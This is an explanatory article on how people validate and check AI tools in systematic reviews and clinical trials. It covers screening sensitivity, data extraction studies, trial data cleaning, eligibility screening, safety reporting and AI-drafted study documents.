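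People check AI screening decisions less thoroughly than AI-drafted text, probably because checking them takes much longer, even though a bad screening decision can do more damage than a clumsy paragraph in a protocol. A person can read a whole draft in an hour, but verifying 5,000 screening decisions means screening 5,000 records. Reviewers who did that would have no use for the tool except as a second reviewer.

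Validating a tool also takes a lot of screening, because relevant records are rare. The reviewers of the blood-pressure studies could screen 500 randomly chosen records themselves, run the tool on the same records and compare the results, but only about 10 of the 500 would be relevant. Even if the tool found all 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to about 70%. To test the tool on all 100 relevant studies, the reviewers would have to screen all 5,000 records, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

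Reviewers who are updating an older review could take a shortcut and test whether the tool finds the studies included in the earlier version. However, the published review may have been in an LLM's training data, which would inflate its score. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate the problem with two medical students. Kai scored 95% in an exam after seeing a leaked copy of it, and Ren scored 68% without cheating. Kai's score is a much worse measure of knowledge than Ren's.

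According to Flemyng, RAISE recommends for now that review authors "proceed with mitigations" when using any tool based on an LLM or other generative AI. They must either have people verify the outputs or validate the tool within the review.

All four organisations also require human oversight, but they use the term more loosely than most readers would expect. Flemyng writes that authors meet the requirement if they take responsibility, justify the tool and report its use, because oversight is at its core about "intentionality and accountability". A team that validated a screening tool properly could therefore claim human oversight even if no one had looked at most of the tool's decisions. Readers who see the phrase in a published review have to look in the methods section to find out what people checked. Cochrane's current template for reporting AI use should help, because it includes the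 degree of oversight and any steps authors took to "review, verify, or override" the outputs. The template in the 2025 statement did not explicitly include this.

### How accurate a screening tool should be

"Comparable to people" is an ambiguous standard because it depends on how many people are screening. One person screening alone finds about 87% of relevant studies, and two people find more. A tool that finds 90% of them would do better than one person but probably worse than two. Flemyng writes that specialists have not agreed on how well a tool should perform or how certain reviewers should be that it performs that well.

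Cochrane has had to choose numbers for its own trial of AI tools, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR). Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues designed it to compare AI workflows with the traditional two-person process in real Cochrane reviews. Like some modern drug trials, it can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without starting again. The researchers will stop using a tool if it crosses either of two limits:

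| Measure | Stop if the measured value is | Stop if even the most optimistic estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The most optimistic estimate is the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose a tool finds 88 of 100 relevant studies. This result is well above the 80% limit, but the interval runs from about 80% to 93%. Even the most optimistic estimate is therefore below 95%, and the researchers would drop the tool. They would also drop a person who screened alone and found 87. They would keep a tool that found 18 of 20 studies, because the interval for such a small test runs from about 70% to 98%. The decision to keep a tool is therefore weak evidence that it is good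 unless it has screened many relevant studies.

Cochrane chose two products for the study, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and says the choice is not an endorsement. It plans to test them in about 15 review updates and expected results in the latter part of 2026. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal relationship with either company.

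Until CESAR's results are published, much of the evidence comes from tests with less demanding comparisons. Nested Knowledge cites a 2025 evaluation, which it calls independent, that found recall above 90% and time savings of about 85% across its whole AI workflow. Recall just above 90% would mean missing up to 10 of the 100 studies in the blood-pressure search, which is slightly better than one person and worse than the 95% that Cochrane wants. The company's summary doesn't report how much the results varied between reviews, which reviewers need to know more than the average. A tool that finds 99% of relevant studies in one review and 81% in another averages 90%, but a team starting a new review can't tell in advance which result it will get.

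Screening also cannot recover studies that the search missed. Some AI search tools have returned fewer than half of the studies that a traditional search found, according to the same summary of RAISE. The March 2026 guidance accepts tools such as Undermind and Elicit for early exploration of the literature but advises against using them for the formal search.

### Checking extracted data

After screening, reviewers extract the details they need from each paper, such as the number of participants, the doses, the average change in blood pressure and the side effects. Two people may extract everything independently and compare their results, or one may extract and the other check. An AI tool can replace either person.

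When checking an extracted value against the paper, the checker has to compare its meaning as well as the number. Suppose a trial with 100 participants per group reports that blood pressure changes had a standard deviation of 15 and a standard error of 1.5. The standard deviation describes how much the participants differ from one another, and the standard error describes how precisely the trial measured their average. If a tool enters 1.5 as the standard deviation, a checker who searches the paper for "1.5" would find it and approve the entry. The trial would then look ten times as precise as it was, and a standard meta-analysis, which combines results and gives more weight to more precise studies, would count it a hundred times as much as it should.

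*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison of AI-assisted data extraction with extraction done entirely by people. It used 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. In the AI-assisted process, Claude extracted the data and a person then verified them. The Claude versions used were 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which process had produced each answer.

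| Result | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data found) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of extracted data that was right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted process was slightly more accurate than the person-only process and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but 9.0% of the items still contained errors after a person had verified them. With about 148 items per study, that is roughly 13 errors per study, about 4 of them major, compared with about 16 errors for the person-only process.

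Nearly everything that either process extracted was correct, and missing items were the most common error in both. This makes checking difficult, because a person who compares each entry with the paper will confirm almost all of them and think the extraction is sound. She will find the missing items only if she also searches the paper for each item left blank.

The two processes gave matching answers for 77.2% of the items. If one was wrong on 9% and the other on 11%, both must have been right on at least 80%, so some of the mismatches were probably between two acceptable answers. The researchers acknowledge that judging agreement and classifying errors was partly subjective. Two-person teams also have to spend time on differences that do not matter when they compare their tables.

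The study measures how good the data were after the human check. The published results do not include the number of errors Claude made before the check, so they do not establish what share of those errors the checkers caught. If Claude was wrong on 20% of the items, the checkers caught more than half of the errors, and if it was wrong on 10%, they caught very few. A team that wanted to check only some of the items would need to know which of these was the case.

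Neither process would have met the CESAR limits for extraction, assuming both studies count sensitivity in the same way. The AI-assisted process found 89.4% of the data and people alone found 86.5%, while CESAR stops using a tool if its sensitivity is below 92%. Cochrane therefore requires more of AI tools than these human reviewers achieved. The higher standard is defensible because a tool that many teams use can repeat one mistake across many reviews, but a tool that fails in CESAR may still be as good as the people it would replace.

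Some researchers have tested AI as an independent second extractor instead. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) compared two tools with human double extraction on 30 articles from three reviews. Elicit, a research assistant built on LLMs, had 92% precision and 92% recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall. The researchers treated the human answers as correct, so a tool was marked wrong whenever it was right and the people were not. The tools' true accuracy may therefore be higher, though two people extracting independently probably made fewer errors than the human-only process in the study with Claude.

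A tool with 92% recall can be more useful as a second extractor than one might expect from that figure. If the tool omits an item that the person found, their results disagree, and the person can check the paper. The danger is that both will miss the same item, which could easily happen with a side effect that appears only in a footnote.

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on extracting data for meta-analyses, and also found that most errors were omissions. All three models had high precision but poor recall. Prompts written for the specific task raised recall by up to 15%. Some of the omissions may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model, and a team that uses a published prompt for a different kind of study may get lower accuracy than was reported.

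The accuracy of AI-assisted extraction varies widely between papers and between kinds of data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics and outcomes research, it averaged 72.9% but ranged from 57.7% to 88.5% between papers. Accuracy was highest for data on the use of health services, such as hospital stays, at 84.2%. Cost data had the most wrong values, an average of 25.4%, and in the worst paper more than half were wrong. Patient characteristics had the most missing values, at 17.9%.

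A team that checked a few papers from this set and happened to pick ones the tool handled well would have trusted it far too much. The team would do better to assess the tool separately on each kind of data, and to have people check all the cost data even if the tool handled hospital stays well.

AI tools are also weaker at extracting data that require interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 case study on connecting infusion pumps to other hospital systems, found high agreement between AI-assisted and manual extraction for structured items, and less for complex ones. Most of the discrepancies came from misclassified or incomplete entries. A tool might correctly copy the number of participants who dropped out but misjudge whether they left because of side effects. A paper may explain the reasons in several places, or not clearly.

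## Checking AI-assisted review of trial data

Unlike a systematic reviewer, who can correct a wrong number in an extraction table, a data manager who finds one in a trial database usually has to ask the hospital, which holds the patient's original record. AI tools can help the data manager decide which of the thousands of values in the database are worth asking about.

### One blood pressure reading

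On a participant's fourth visit in a blood-pressure trial, the nurse writes her systolic pressure (the upper number) in the hospital record as 148. The coordinator mistypes it as 184 when copying it into the case report form.

If an AI tool had filled in the form, the coordinator would have decided whether to accept its value. She would need to see the passage in the record and know which reading the protocol requires. A nurse may take three readings at one visit, and a tool that copies the first is wrong if the protocol calls for the average, even though that number is in the record. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 13 trial coordinators, who worked faster when correcting spreadsheets that AI had pre-filled than when filling in empty ones. However, they were extracting details from trial protocols,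 which are usually tidier than patient records.

The database then runs automatic checks using fixed rules, such as "systolic pressure must be between 70 and 250". Under the European Medicines Agency text of the ICH guideline, sponsors should consider using such checks based on risk and validate the ones they use. If the coordinator had typed 1480, the form would have alerted her at once, but 184 passes because many people with high blood pressure have readings that high.

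An AI tool can compare the value with the rest of the participant's data. It flags 184 as a possible error because her earlier readings were 151, 147 and 149, she has missed no doses and she has reported no symptoms. Tools that use LLMs can also read free text, which fixed rules cannot. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025) gives the example of an event described as "severe nausea requiring hospitalization" but coded as mild.

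The data manager decides whether to dismiss the flag or send a query. He needs to see the flagged value, the participant's other readings, the reason for the flag, and anything in the database that could explain a sudden rise, such as a new medicine. He should not see whether she receives the drug or the placebo. Under the European Medicines Agency text, sponsor staff who deal with the hospitals in a blinded trial should not normally have information that reveals the treatment. A tool with access to the treatment codes could reveal it with a flag such as "unexpectedly high for a participant on active treatment".

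Even if he is sure that 184 should be 148, he can't simply swap the digits. The sponsor should not change data that the investigator entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed to it in advance. The guideline allows a computerised system to make corrections, which the record must attribute to that system, but an AI tool acting for the sponsor would break the rule if it changed readings without the investigator's prior agreement.

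The wording of the query matters too. If an AI tool writes "Please confirm that this should be 148", a busy coordinator may agree without opening the hospital record. If it writes "Please check the systolic pressure against the source", she has to look at the record because the query gives her no value to agree to.

At the hospital, the coordinator opens the record, finds 148 and corrects the form. She should base the correction on source records from around the time of the original entry, not on her memory of the visit. The investigator is responsible for the result. If the record also shows 184, the query has uncovered a medical problem, and the physician responsible for the participant must decide what to do. That decision should not have to wait for a query, which might arrive weeks after the visit.

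Before the final analysis, the sponsor restricts editing of the database, a step known as database lock. The data manager confirms that staff have completed the planned checks and resolved the errors that matter, and the investigator endorses the hospital's data. After the sponsor unblinds the trial, changes to the data should happen only in exceptional circumstances, with the investigator's authorisation and an explanation in the trial report. A sponsor therefore can't freely correct errors that a better AI tool finds after unblinding. By then people know who received the drug, so even an honest correction could look like an attempt to improve the result.

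### False flags and missed discrepancies

Suppose the coordinator had typed 138 instead of 184. The value would pass the range check and fit the participant's other readings, so the AI tool would not flag it. The data manager would have no flag to accept or reject, and the hospital would never receive a query.

A false flag, by contrast, is visible and has a fairly predictable cost. Someone at the hospital opens the record, confirms the value and replies. Purri and colleagues put the cost of a query at $126.50, the midpoint of a published range of $28 to $225. They also cite an industry study in which 51% of medical reviewers' queries led to no change in the data, though some of those queries were only meant to clarify something and so weren't wasted.

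If each of the 20 hospitals reports 6,000 values, the blood-pressure trial will collect 120,000. Suppose 1% of them are wrong and an AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (invented numbers). The tool flags 1,080 of the 1,200 errors and 1,188 correct values. The data manager then has 2,268 flags to judge, slightly more than half of them false. The tool misses the other 120 errors, which are about one in every 980 of the 117,732 unflagged values.

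Sponsors get complaints from hospitals about false flags, but not about errors that no one has noticed. A sponsor that adjusts its tool in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it flag less, and will probably think the tool has improved.

Some missed errors matter more than others. Typing 138 instead of 148 for one participant changes the average of a group of 200 by 0.05, which would not affect the trial's conclusion. The same mistake throughout one hospital's data could matter more, and so could a single unrecorded stroke. A sponsor that counts missed discrepancies without weighing their importance could prefer a tool that finds hundreds of typing errors to one that finds the stroke.

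### Comparing the database with the hospital record

Source data verification is the usual way to find plausible but incorrect values. A monitor who compares the form with the hospital record would notice that 138 should be 148.

But monitors often check only part of the data. In the blood-pressure trial, a monitor would probably verify the final blood pressure readings and the serious adverse events, and much less of the rest.

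Source data verification can't reveal an error in the source. If a nurse used a cuff that was too small and recorded 160 for a participant whose blood pressure was 148, the form and the record would agree. An AI tool that compares visits might flag the jump from earlier readings. The two methods therefore find partly different errors, and a sponsor that replaced all of its verification with an AI tool would no longer find copying mistakes that produce plausible values.

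Verification is also weaker if the monitor reads only the passage that an AI extraction tool has highlighted. That passage will usually contain the number entered in the form, but the monitor has to read the rest of the visit record to learn whether the nurse took a second reading or later crossed out the first.

People copying data without AI also make mistakes, and got 11% of items wrong in the study by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues. The data came from journal articles, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a coordinator miscopies a reading.

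### A vendor's test of AI-assisted data cleaning

Purri and two colleagues tested whether an AI tool helps people find discrepancies in trial data. All three work for Octozi, the company that makes the tool. The tool, also called Octozi, combines fixed rules with LLMs derived from Llama 4. Ten reviewers, each with at least two years' experience, checked synthetic patient data that the team built from a real cancer trial. In 10% of the data points, the team had planted discrepancies, such as a medicine that did not suit the side effect it was meant to treat. Each reviewer worked for 30 minutes with a spreadsheet and then for 30 minutes with Octozi on different data of similar difficulty.

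The reviewers correctly judged an average of 3.4 data points with the spreadsheet and about 20 with the tool. Their error rate fell from 54.7% to 8.5%. The published totals and percentages imply these counts for all ten reviewers together:

| | Spreadsheet | Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies flagged | 29 | 96 |
| Discrepancies missed | 5 | 12 |
| Clean data wrongly flagged | 36 | 7 |
| Clean data correctly passed | 5 | 109 |
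| Total judged | 75 | 224 |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false flags. The reviewers missed 5 of the 34 discrepancies they judged (15%) with the spreadsheet and 12 of 108 (11%) with Octozi, a difference small enough to be chance. The tool helped them review about three times as much data, which is valuable, but the study is weak evidence that it made them better at recognising a discrepancy when they reached one.

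The reviewers may even have made the tool's output less sensitive. On the test data, Octozi's algorithms alone found 97.5% of the discrepancies, and 77.2% of their flags were correct. If they did equally well on the data that the reviewers judged, they would have flagged about 105 of the 108 discrepancies and raised about 31 false flags. The reviewers ended with 96 correct flags and 7 false ones, so they would have removed about 24 false flags but also dismissed about 9 correct ones. That could do more harm than good if a missed discrepancy is much more harmful than an unnecessary query.

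The study design also favoured Octozi. Every reviewer used the spreadsheet first, so they had already practised by the second session. They had a 10-minute briefing before the spreadsheet session, but a tutorial and hands-on practice with known discrepancies before using Octozi. Octozi shows the most suspicious entries first, which is useful in real work but makes the two sessions hard to compare.

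In a real trial, where discrepancies are rarer, a smaller share of the reviewers' flags would probably be correct. Nearly half of the data points they judged in the study contained a discrepancy. If only 2% did, and reviewers using Octozi still found the same share of discrepancies and wrongly flagged the same share of clean data, they would find 18 of the 20 discrepancies in 1,000 data points and raise 59 false flags. About 23% of their flags would then be correct, compared with 93% in the study.

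Purri and colleagues estimate that the tool could save $5.1 million in a large cancer trial. Of this, $4.2 million would be revenue from selling the drug five days earlier. Three senior medical monitors estimated the five days using their own judgement, and the experiment did not measure how long it takes to lock a database.

### Matching patients to the eligibility criteria

When an AI tool searches medical records for suitable patients, the coordinator can reject its suggestions, but the investigator decides who is eligible. The European Medicines Agency text lists eligibility among the decisions for which investigators need timely data.

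For each criterion, the investigator needs to see the tool's answer, the passage it is based on and the date of that passage. She also needs to know whether "no stroke" means a physician recorded that the patient has never had one, or only that the tool found no mention of a stroke. In the second case, someone has to ask the patient.

A tool that is accurate on individual criteria can still make errors for most patients. Wójcik and colleagues report that TrialGPT judged individual criteria with 87.3% accuracy. If a trial had ten criteria and the errors were independent, the tool would get all ten right for only about 26% of patients. Some of these errors would not change whether the patient is found eligible, since a patient who fails three criteria is still ineligible if the tool detects only two. Wójcik and colleagues add that researchers have tested TrialGPT and similar systems mostly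 on English-language records.

Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, compared manual screening with screening assisted by an LLM tool called RECTIFIER. Their randomised, blinded study, published in JAMA, covered 4,476 patients screened for an ongoing heart failure trial, according to Physician's Weekly (2025). *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, in Journal for Clinical Studies, reports that 20.4% of patients were found eligible with the tool, compared with 12.7% with manual screening. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same share of eligible patients, so if the staff's final decisions were right, manual screening had missed, or had not yet reached, more than a third of the patients it could have found.

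POZ's *AI Tool Boosts Clinical Trials* reports that staff also screened the patients before counting them as eligible, so the result reflects the work of both the tool and the staff. The staff's check protects patients from being wrongly entered into the trial, but the eligibility rates do not measure how many suitable patients the tool rejected.

Three of the researchers, Aronson, Blood and Unlu, hold recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment*. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that an earlier evaluation of RECTIFIER by Unlu and colleagues found it 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. The largest gap was in recognising symptomatic heart failure, which takes more interpretation than reading a laboratory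 value.

*Translating evidence into practice* directly measured how many eligible patients an adapted version of TrialGPT missed, using an expert reference. Among 149 patients, the tool found 9 of the 11 who were eligible and wrongly put forward 3 others. In a subset of 55 patients, which also included 11 eligible ones, manual screening found only 4. The staff were more cautious than the tool, wrongly putting forward just one patient, and so missed most of the eligible ones. With so few eligible patients, the tool's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

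The gains were smaller in a randomised evaluation that Parikh and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2026. Staff reviewed the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with the help of a language model. Accuracy was 76.5% with the model and 71.1% without it, which suggests that human oversight of the model still left nearly a quarter of the answers wrong. A review took 37.4 minutes with the model and 37.8 without it. The model helped most with biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment, but automation bias limited the results in some areas. The researchers still consider human oversight essential, according to Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening*.

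Tools can also be designed to refer unclear cases to a person. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system for early cancer trials that classifies patients as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous. When information is missing or unclear, the system emails the investigator. An LLM then extracts the new information from her reply, and fixed rules use it to classify the patient again. This directs her attention to the cases that need it, though so far the evaluation has used only synthetic patients. The LLM can also lose information from her reply. If she writes "no stroke, but a mini-stroke in 2021" and the LLM keeps only "no stroke", the system may classify the patient as eligible as if she had confirmed it. She should therefore see what the LLM extracted before the classification changes.

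### Coding adverse events

Participants and physicians describe the same side effect in many ways, so sponsors translate these descriptions into standard terms, usually from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). An AI tool can suggest a term, and a trained coder accepts or changes it. The coder needs to see the investigator's original words, the suggested term and the closest alternatives.

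In the blood-pressure trial, 17 participants on the drug had dizziness. Suppose some of them said "the room was spinning" and the tool coded 6 of them as vertigo, a separate term. The table of side effects would then show 11 cases of dizziness. A physician who carefully compared the study report with the table would find that they matched. She could find the problem only by reading the original descriptions or looking at related terms together.

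Some of the 6 may really have had vertigo. When the description is unclear, the coder should query the hospital instead of choosing the more likely term. Neither the coder nor the tool should change "chest pain" to "angina", because that would be a diagnosis, which the participant's physician should make.

Coding errors are easier to find when the tool makes them inconsistently. If it codes "light-headed" as dizziness 30 times and as something else twice, a coder who sorts the list by original wording will notice the two exceptions, but if it makes the same mistake all 32 times, none of the entries will stand out.

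### Comparing hospitals

In central statistical monitoring, the sponsor looks for hospitals whose data differ from those of other hospitals. A hospital may report very few side effects, or blood pressure readings that hardly vary between participants. The cause could be invented data, a faulty device or an unusual group of patients. A statistical model can detect the pattern but usually can't identify the cause.

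The European Medicines Agency text describes centralised monitoring as an evaluation by the sponsor's qualified and trained people, such as a medical monitor, a data manager or a statistician. A model's risk score is therefore only a starting point for the lead monitor, who decides whether to call the hospital, visit it or do nothing. The monitor needs to see the data behind the score, how many participants the data come from and how other hospitals compare.

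She should also expect false alarms. If a model compares 20 hospitals on 50 measures and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10 of the 1,000 comparisons will raise one even if nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make real problems harder to notice, especially since each hospital in the blood-pressure trial has only about 20 participants. Purri and colleagues make a similar point about small trials, though they are promoting a competing method.

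When the model misses a hospital with problems, the error is harder to discover than a missed reading because the sponsor may use the scores to decide where to send monitors. The guideline allows centralised monitoring to reduce or even replace visits, so a hospital with a low score may get fewer visits, leaving fewer chances to find out that the score was wrong. Sending monitors to a few low-scoring hospitals would help to test the model.

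### Safety reports

When a participant has a serious adverse event, the hospital sends a report to the sponsor's safety team. The team registers it, judges its urgency, enters the details in a database, checks their quality and has a physician assess the case. AI tools can extract the details, translate the text or look for duplicate reports. A safety specialist can compare an extracted date or dose with the report, then accept or correct it.

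The investigator and the sponsor's physician make the medical judgement of whether the drug caused the event. Under the European Medicines Agency text, the sponsor also compares the reaction with the drug's known safety information to decide whether it was expected. The sponsor must quickly report to the regulators any serious, unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused. An AI tool that wrongly labels a reaction as expected can therefore delay a warning. The physician who checks the tool's decision needs to see the safety information as well as the case.

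The main international advice on AI in this work comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working group included regulators, companies and academics. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) covers drug safety in general, including after approval, and offers principles instead of detailed instructions. It distinguishes oversight by a "human in the loop", where the decision comes from a person interacting with the machine, from oversight by a "human on the loop", where the machine produces a decision or result by itself and a person checks it.

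The amount of oversight should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether the tool works unchecked. FDA's draft guidance uses two similar factors. For example, a sponsor might let a tool sort incoming reports and check its work only afterwards, but have a physician take part in every judgement about causality. CIOMS expects the level of oversight to depend on whether the task is routine or needs expert judgement. It also says that some AI systems may eventually develop refined medical judgement.

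According to CIOMS, human oversight starts before anyone reviews an output. People should define acceptable performance, choose realistic test data and keep assessing quality once the tool is in use. If a tool looks for something rare, such as duplicate reports, its test data may need extra examples, because a random sample would contain too few.

Wrongly merging two reports is more dangerous than missing a duplicate. If two participants at the same hospital faint on the same day and the tool merges their reports as duplicates, one event disappears from the count. Before confirming a merge, the safety specialist should see both original reports and the participants' codes.

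Reviewers have to check a tool's explanation against the source. CIOMS warns that methods for explaining a model's output produce plausible hypotheses about how the model reached it, without guaranteeing that they are correct. A physician who reads "probably related, because the rash began two days after the first dose" still has to check the dates and look for other causes.

The sponsor's physician and the investigator both assess the case, so each can normally catch the other's mistakes. They are less likely to do so if both work from the same AI summary. If the summary leaves out that the participant started a new antibiotic the day before a rash appeared, both may blame the trial drug, and their agreement will seem to confirm that the drug caused the rash.

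## Checking AI-drafted study documents

The documents about a trial can be misleading even when every value in its database is correct. LLMs can draft all the main documents: the protocol, the consent form, individual participant narratives, the clinical study report and the journal paper. Software can compare a draft's numbers with their sources, but a person has to judge whether the text gives a fair account of the results.

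### Who drafts, reviews and signs

Companies divide the work differently. In the blood-pressure trial, a typical arrangement would be:

| Document | Who drafts it, with an LLM | Who reviews it | Who signs it or appears as author | What that commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Sponsor's medical writer, physician and statistician | Other sponsor experts, then the ethics committee | Sponsor and investigators | Running the trial as written |
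| Consent form | Sponsor's staff; each hospital adapts it | Investigator and ethics committee | Participant, and the person who explained the trial | Participant: agreeing to take part; staff member: having explained the trial |
| Safety narrative | Medical writer or safety specialist | Sponsor's physician | Usually no separate signature | Covered by the study report's signature |
| Clinical study report | Medical writer and statistician | Sponsor's physician and other experts | An investigator or the sponsor's medical officer | Having read it and believing it accurate |
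| Journal paper | Authors, often with a medical writer | All authors, then editors and peer reviewers | Authors | Answering for the whole work |

A mistake in the protocol affects every hospital in the trial. Suppose the sponsor's physician wants to exclude anyone who has had a stroke in the past six months, and an LLM simplifies this to "no recent stroke". All 20 investigators have agreed to the same sentence, but one may take "recent" to mean the past month and another the past year. Because the trial has no results yet, a checker has to compare the draft with the decisions the sponsor's team has recorded and with the rest of the protocol.

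ICH adopted a standard template for clinical trial protocols in November 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*). A template makes a missing section easier to notice, but it doesn't help with a vague criterion under the right heading.

The consent form is a plain-language version of the protocol for people deciding whether to take part. Participants usually can't check it themselves, so if an LLM leaves out a risk and neither the investigator nor the ethics committee notices, they agree to the trial without being told about that risk.

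A safety narrative is a short account of what happened to one participant. ICH's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996), known as E3, calls for one for each death, each other serious adverse event, and certain other significant events. The narrative should cover the event's nature and intensity, its timing relative to the drug, relevant laboratory results, whether and when the participant stopped the drug, and the investigator's opinion on the cause. It should also include relevant illnesses and other medicines.

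A checker can use this list to look for omissions. If the narrative about the participant who fainted leaves out when she last took the drug, the gap is obvious. It is harder to notice that an LLM has listed her thyroid tablets but left out a diuretic she started the week before, which could also have made her faint. The narrative looks complete because it has a sentence about other medicines, so the checker has to compare it with her full medication record.

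E3 also covers the study report as a whole, and it remains the current text in the EU, according to EMA's *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*. The principal or coordinating investigator signs the report, or the sponsor's responsible medical officer does, depending on the regulator. EMA's *Coordinating investigator signature of clinical study reports* gives guidance on choosing the investigator who signs for a trial at several hospitals. On ICH's sample form, the signer confirms that they have read the report and believe it accurately describes the trial and its findings.

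This wording requires the signer to have read the report but not to have compared it with anything, so the physician who approved the wrong dizziness count could have signed the statement honestly. A coordinating investigator is even less able to check the report, because she has first-hand knowledge of only one of the 20 hospitals.

### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

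1. Contribute substantially to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An LLM can produce a draft, but it can't meet ICMJE's fourth criterion for authorship, which is accountability for the work. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. If a reader asks two years later why the paper reports 14 cases of dizziness and the trial registry 17, an author has to find the answer and correct the error. A medical writer who only helps with the text does not qualify as an author either and belongs in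 the acknowledgements.

The second criterion matters more when an LLM writes most of the paper. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) describes a system, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that drafts a complete manuscript, from the title to the references. Researchers who used it would not have drafted the paper themselves, so to qualify as authors they would have to review it critically rather than approve it after a quick read.

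ICMJE expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of a paper and to have confidence in the integrity of those contributions. They don't each have to verify every number. No co-author is responsible for a passage written by an LLM unless one of them accepts responsibility for it, so it would make sense to assign each AI-drafted section to a named co-author.

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors should disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, they should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and use in data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. Correcting spelling and grammar with AI is generally acceptable, but editors should consider AI-generated content in the context of the work, according to ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*. Failure to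 disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*. If the sponsor's medical writer used an LLM without telling the physicians named as authors, the physicians could unknowingly submit a false disclosure, so they should ask the writer before they submit.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

People who read a draft from start to finish tend to judge whether it sounds right. To verify it, they can split it into separate factual claims and link each one to a table, a record or a published paper.

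Suppose the blood-pressure trial ends with dizziness in 14 of the 200 participants on the drug and 9 of the 200 on placebo (new invented numbers). An LLM writes: "Dizziness was the most frequent adverse event on the drug (14 participants, 7.0%). It led two participants to stop treatment, which is consistent with earlier trials of similar drugs." These two sentences contain six claims:

| Claim | Source | Who or what can check it |
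|---|---|---|
| 14 participants on the drug had dizziness | Table of adverse events | Software |
| 14 participants are 7.0% of the group | Number of participants treated | Software |
| No other adverse event was more frequent | Table of adverse events | Software |
| Two participants with dizziness stopped treatment | List of participants who stopped | Software |
| They stopped because of the dizziness | Their individual records | A person, if the records are unclear |
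| Earlier trials had similar results | The cited papers | A person |

The link has to lead to the right group of participants as well as the right number. ICH asks for every table and figure to identify the participants it covers, and expects the safety analysis to include everyone who took at least one dose. If 3 of the 200 people in the drug group never took the drug, the correct percentage is 7.1% (14 of 197), not 7.0% (14 of 200). A program that only searched the report for "7.0%" might find it in another table and approve the incorrect claim.

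*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a tool that checks a trial's tables, figures and listings. Ordinary programmed rules decide whether the numbers are right and consistent, because Lu and colleagues do not consider LLMs a reliable substitute for programmed statistical checks. An LLM can help by recognising that differently worded labels, such as "dizziness" and "feeling dizzy", mean the same thing. On material with varied labels, this raised the tool's recall from 58.8% to 99.3%.

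PROVE does not check prose, so to apply the same idea to a study report, someone would first have to turn its sentences into claims. An LLM could do that, but any claim it left out would go unchecked, so a person should confirm that the claims cover every sentence.

If a second LLM does all the checking, it may miss many errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers asked an LLM to review extracted data in which they had planted errors. It found few of them, although its comments were confident and cited page numbers. The study concerned a literature review, but someone checking a study report could also be misled by a comment that cites the right page but misreads it.

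*InformGen* (2025) reports a better result for consent forms. Across 100 trials, GPT-4o and human annotators rated the drafts as similarly accurate overall, with GPT-4o somewhat stricter. They may still have found different errors. If a person and a model each reject 10 of 100 claims, they may have rejected the same 10 claims or have none in common. A sponsor that wants to rely on the model needs to know how often it accepts a claim that the person rejects.

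### Errors to look for

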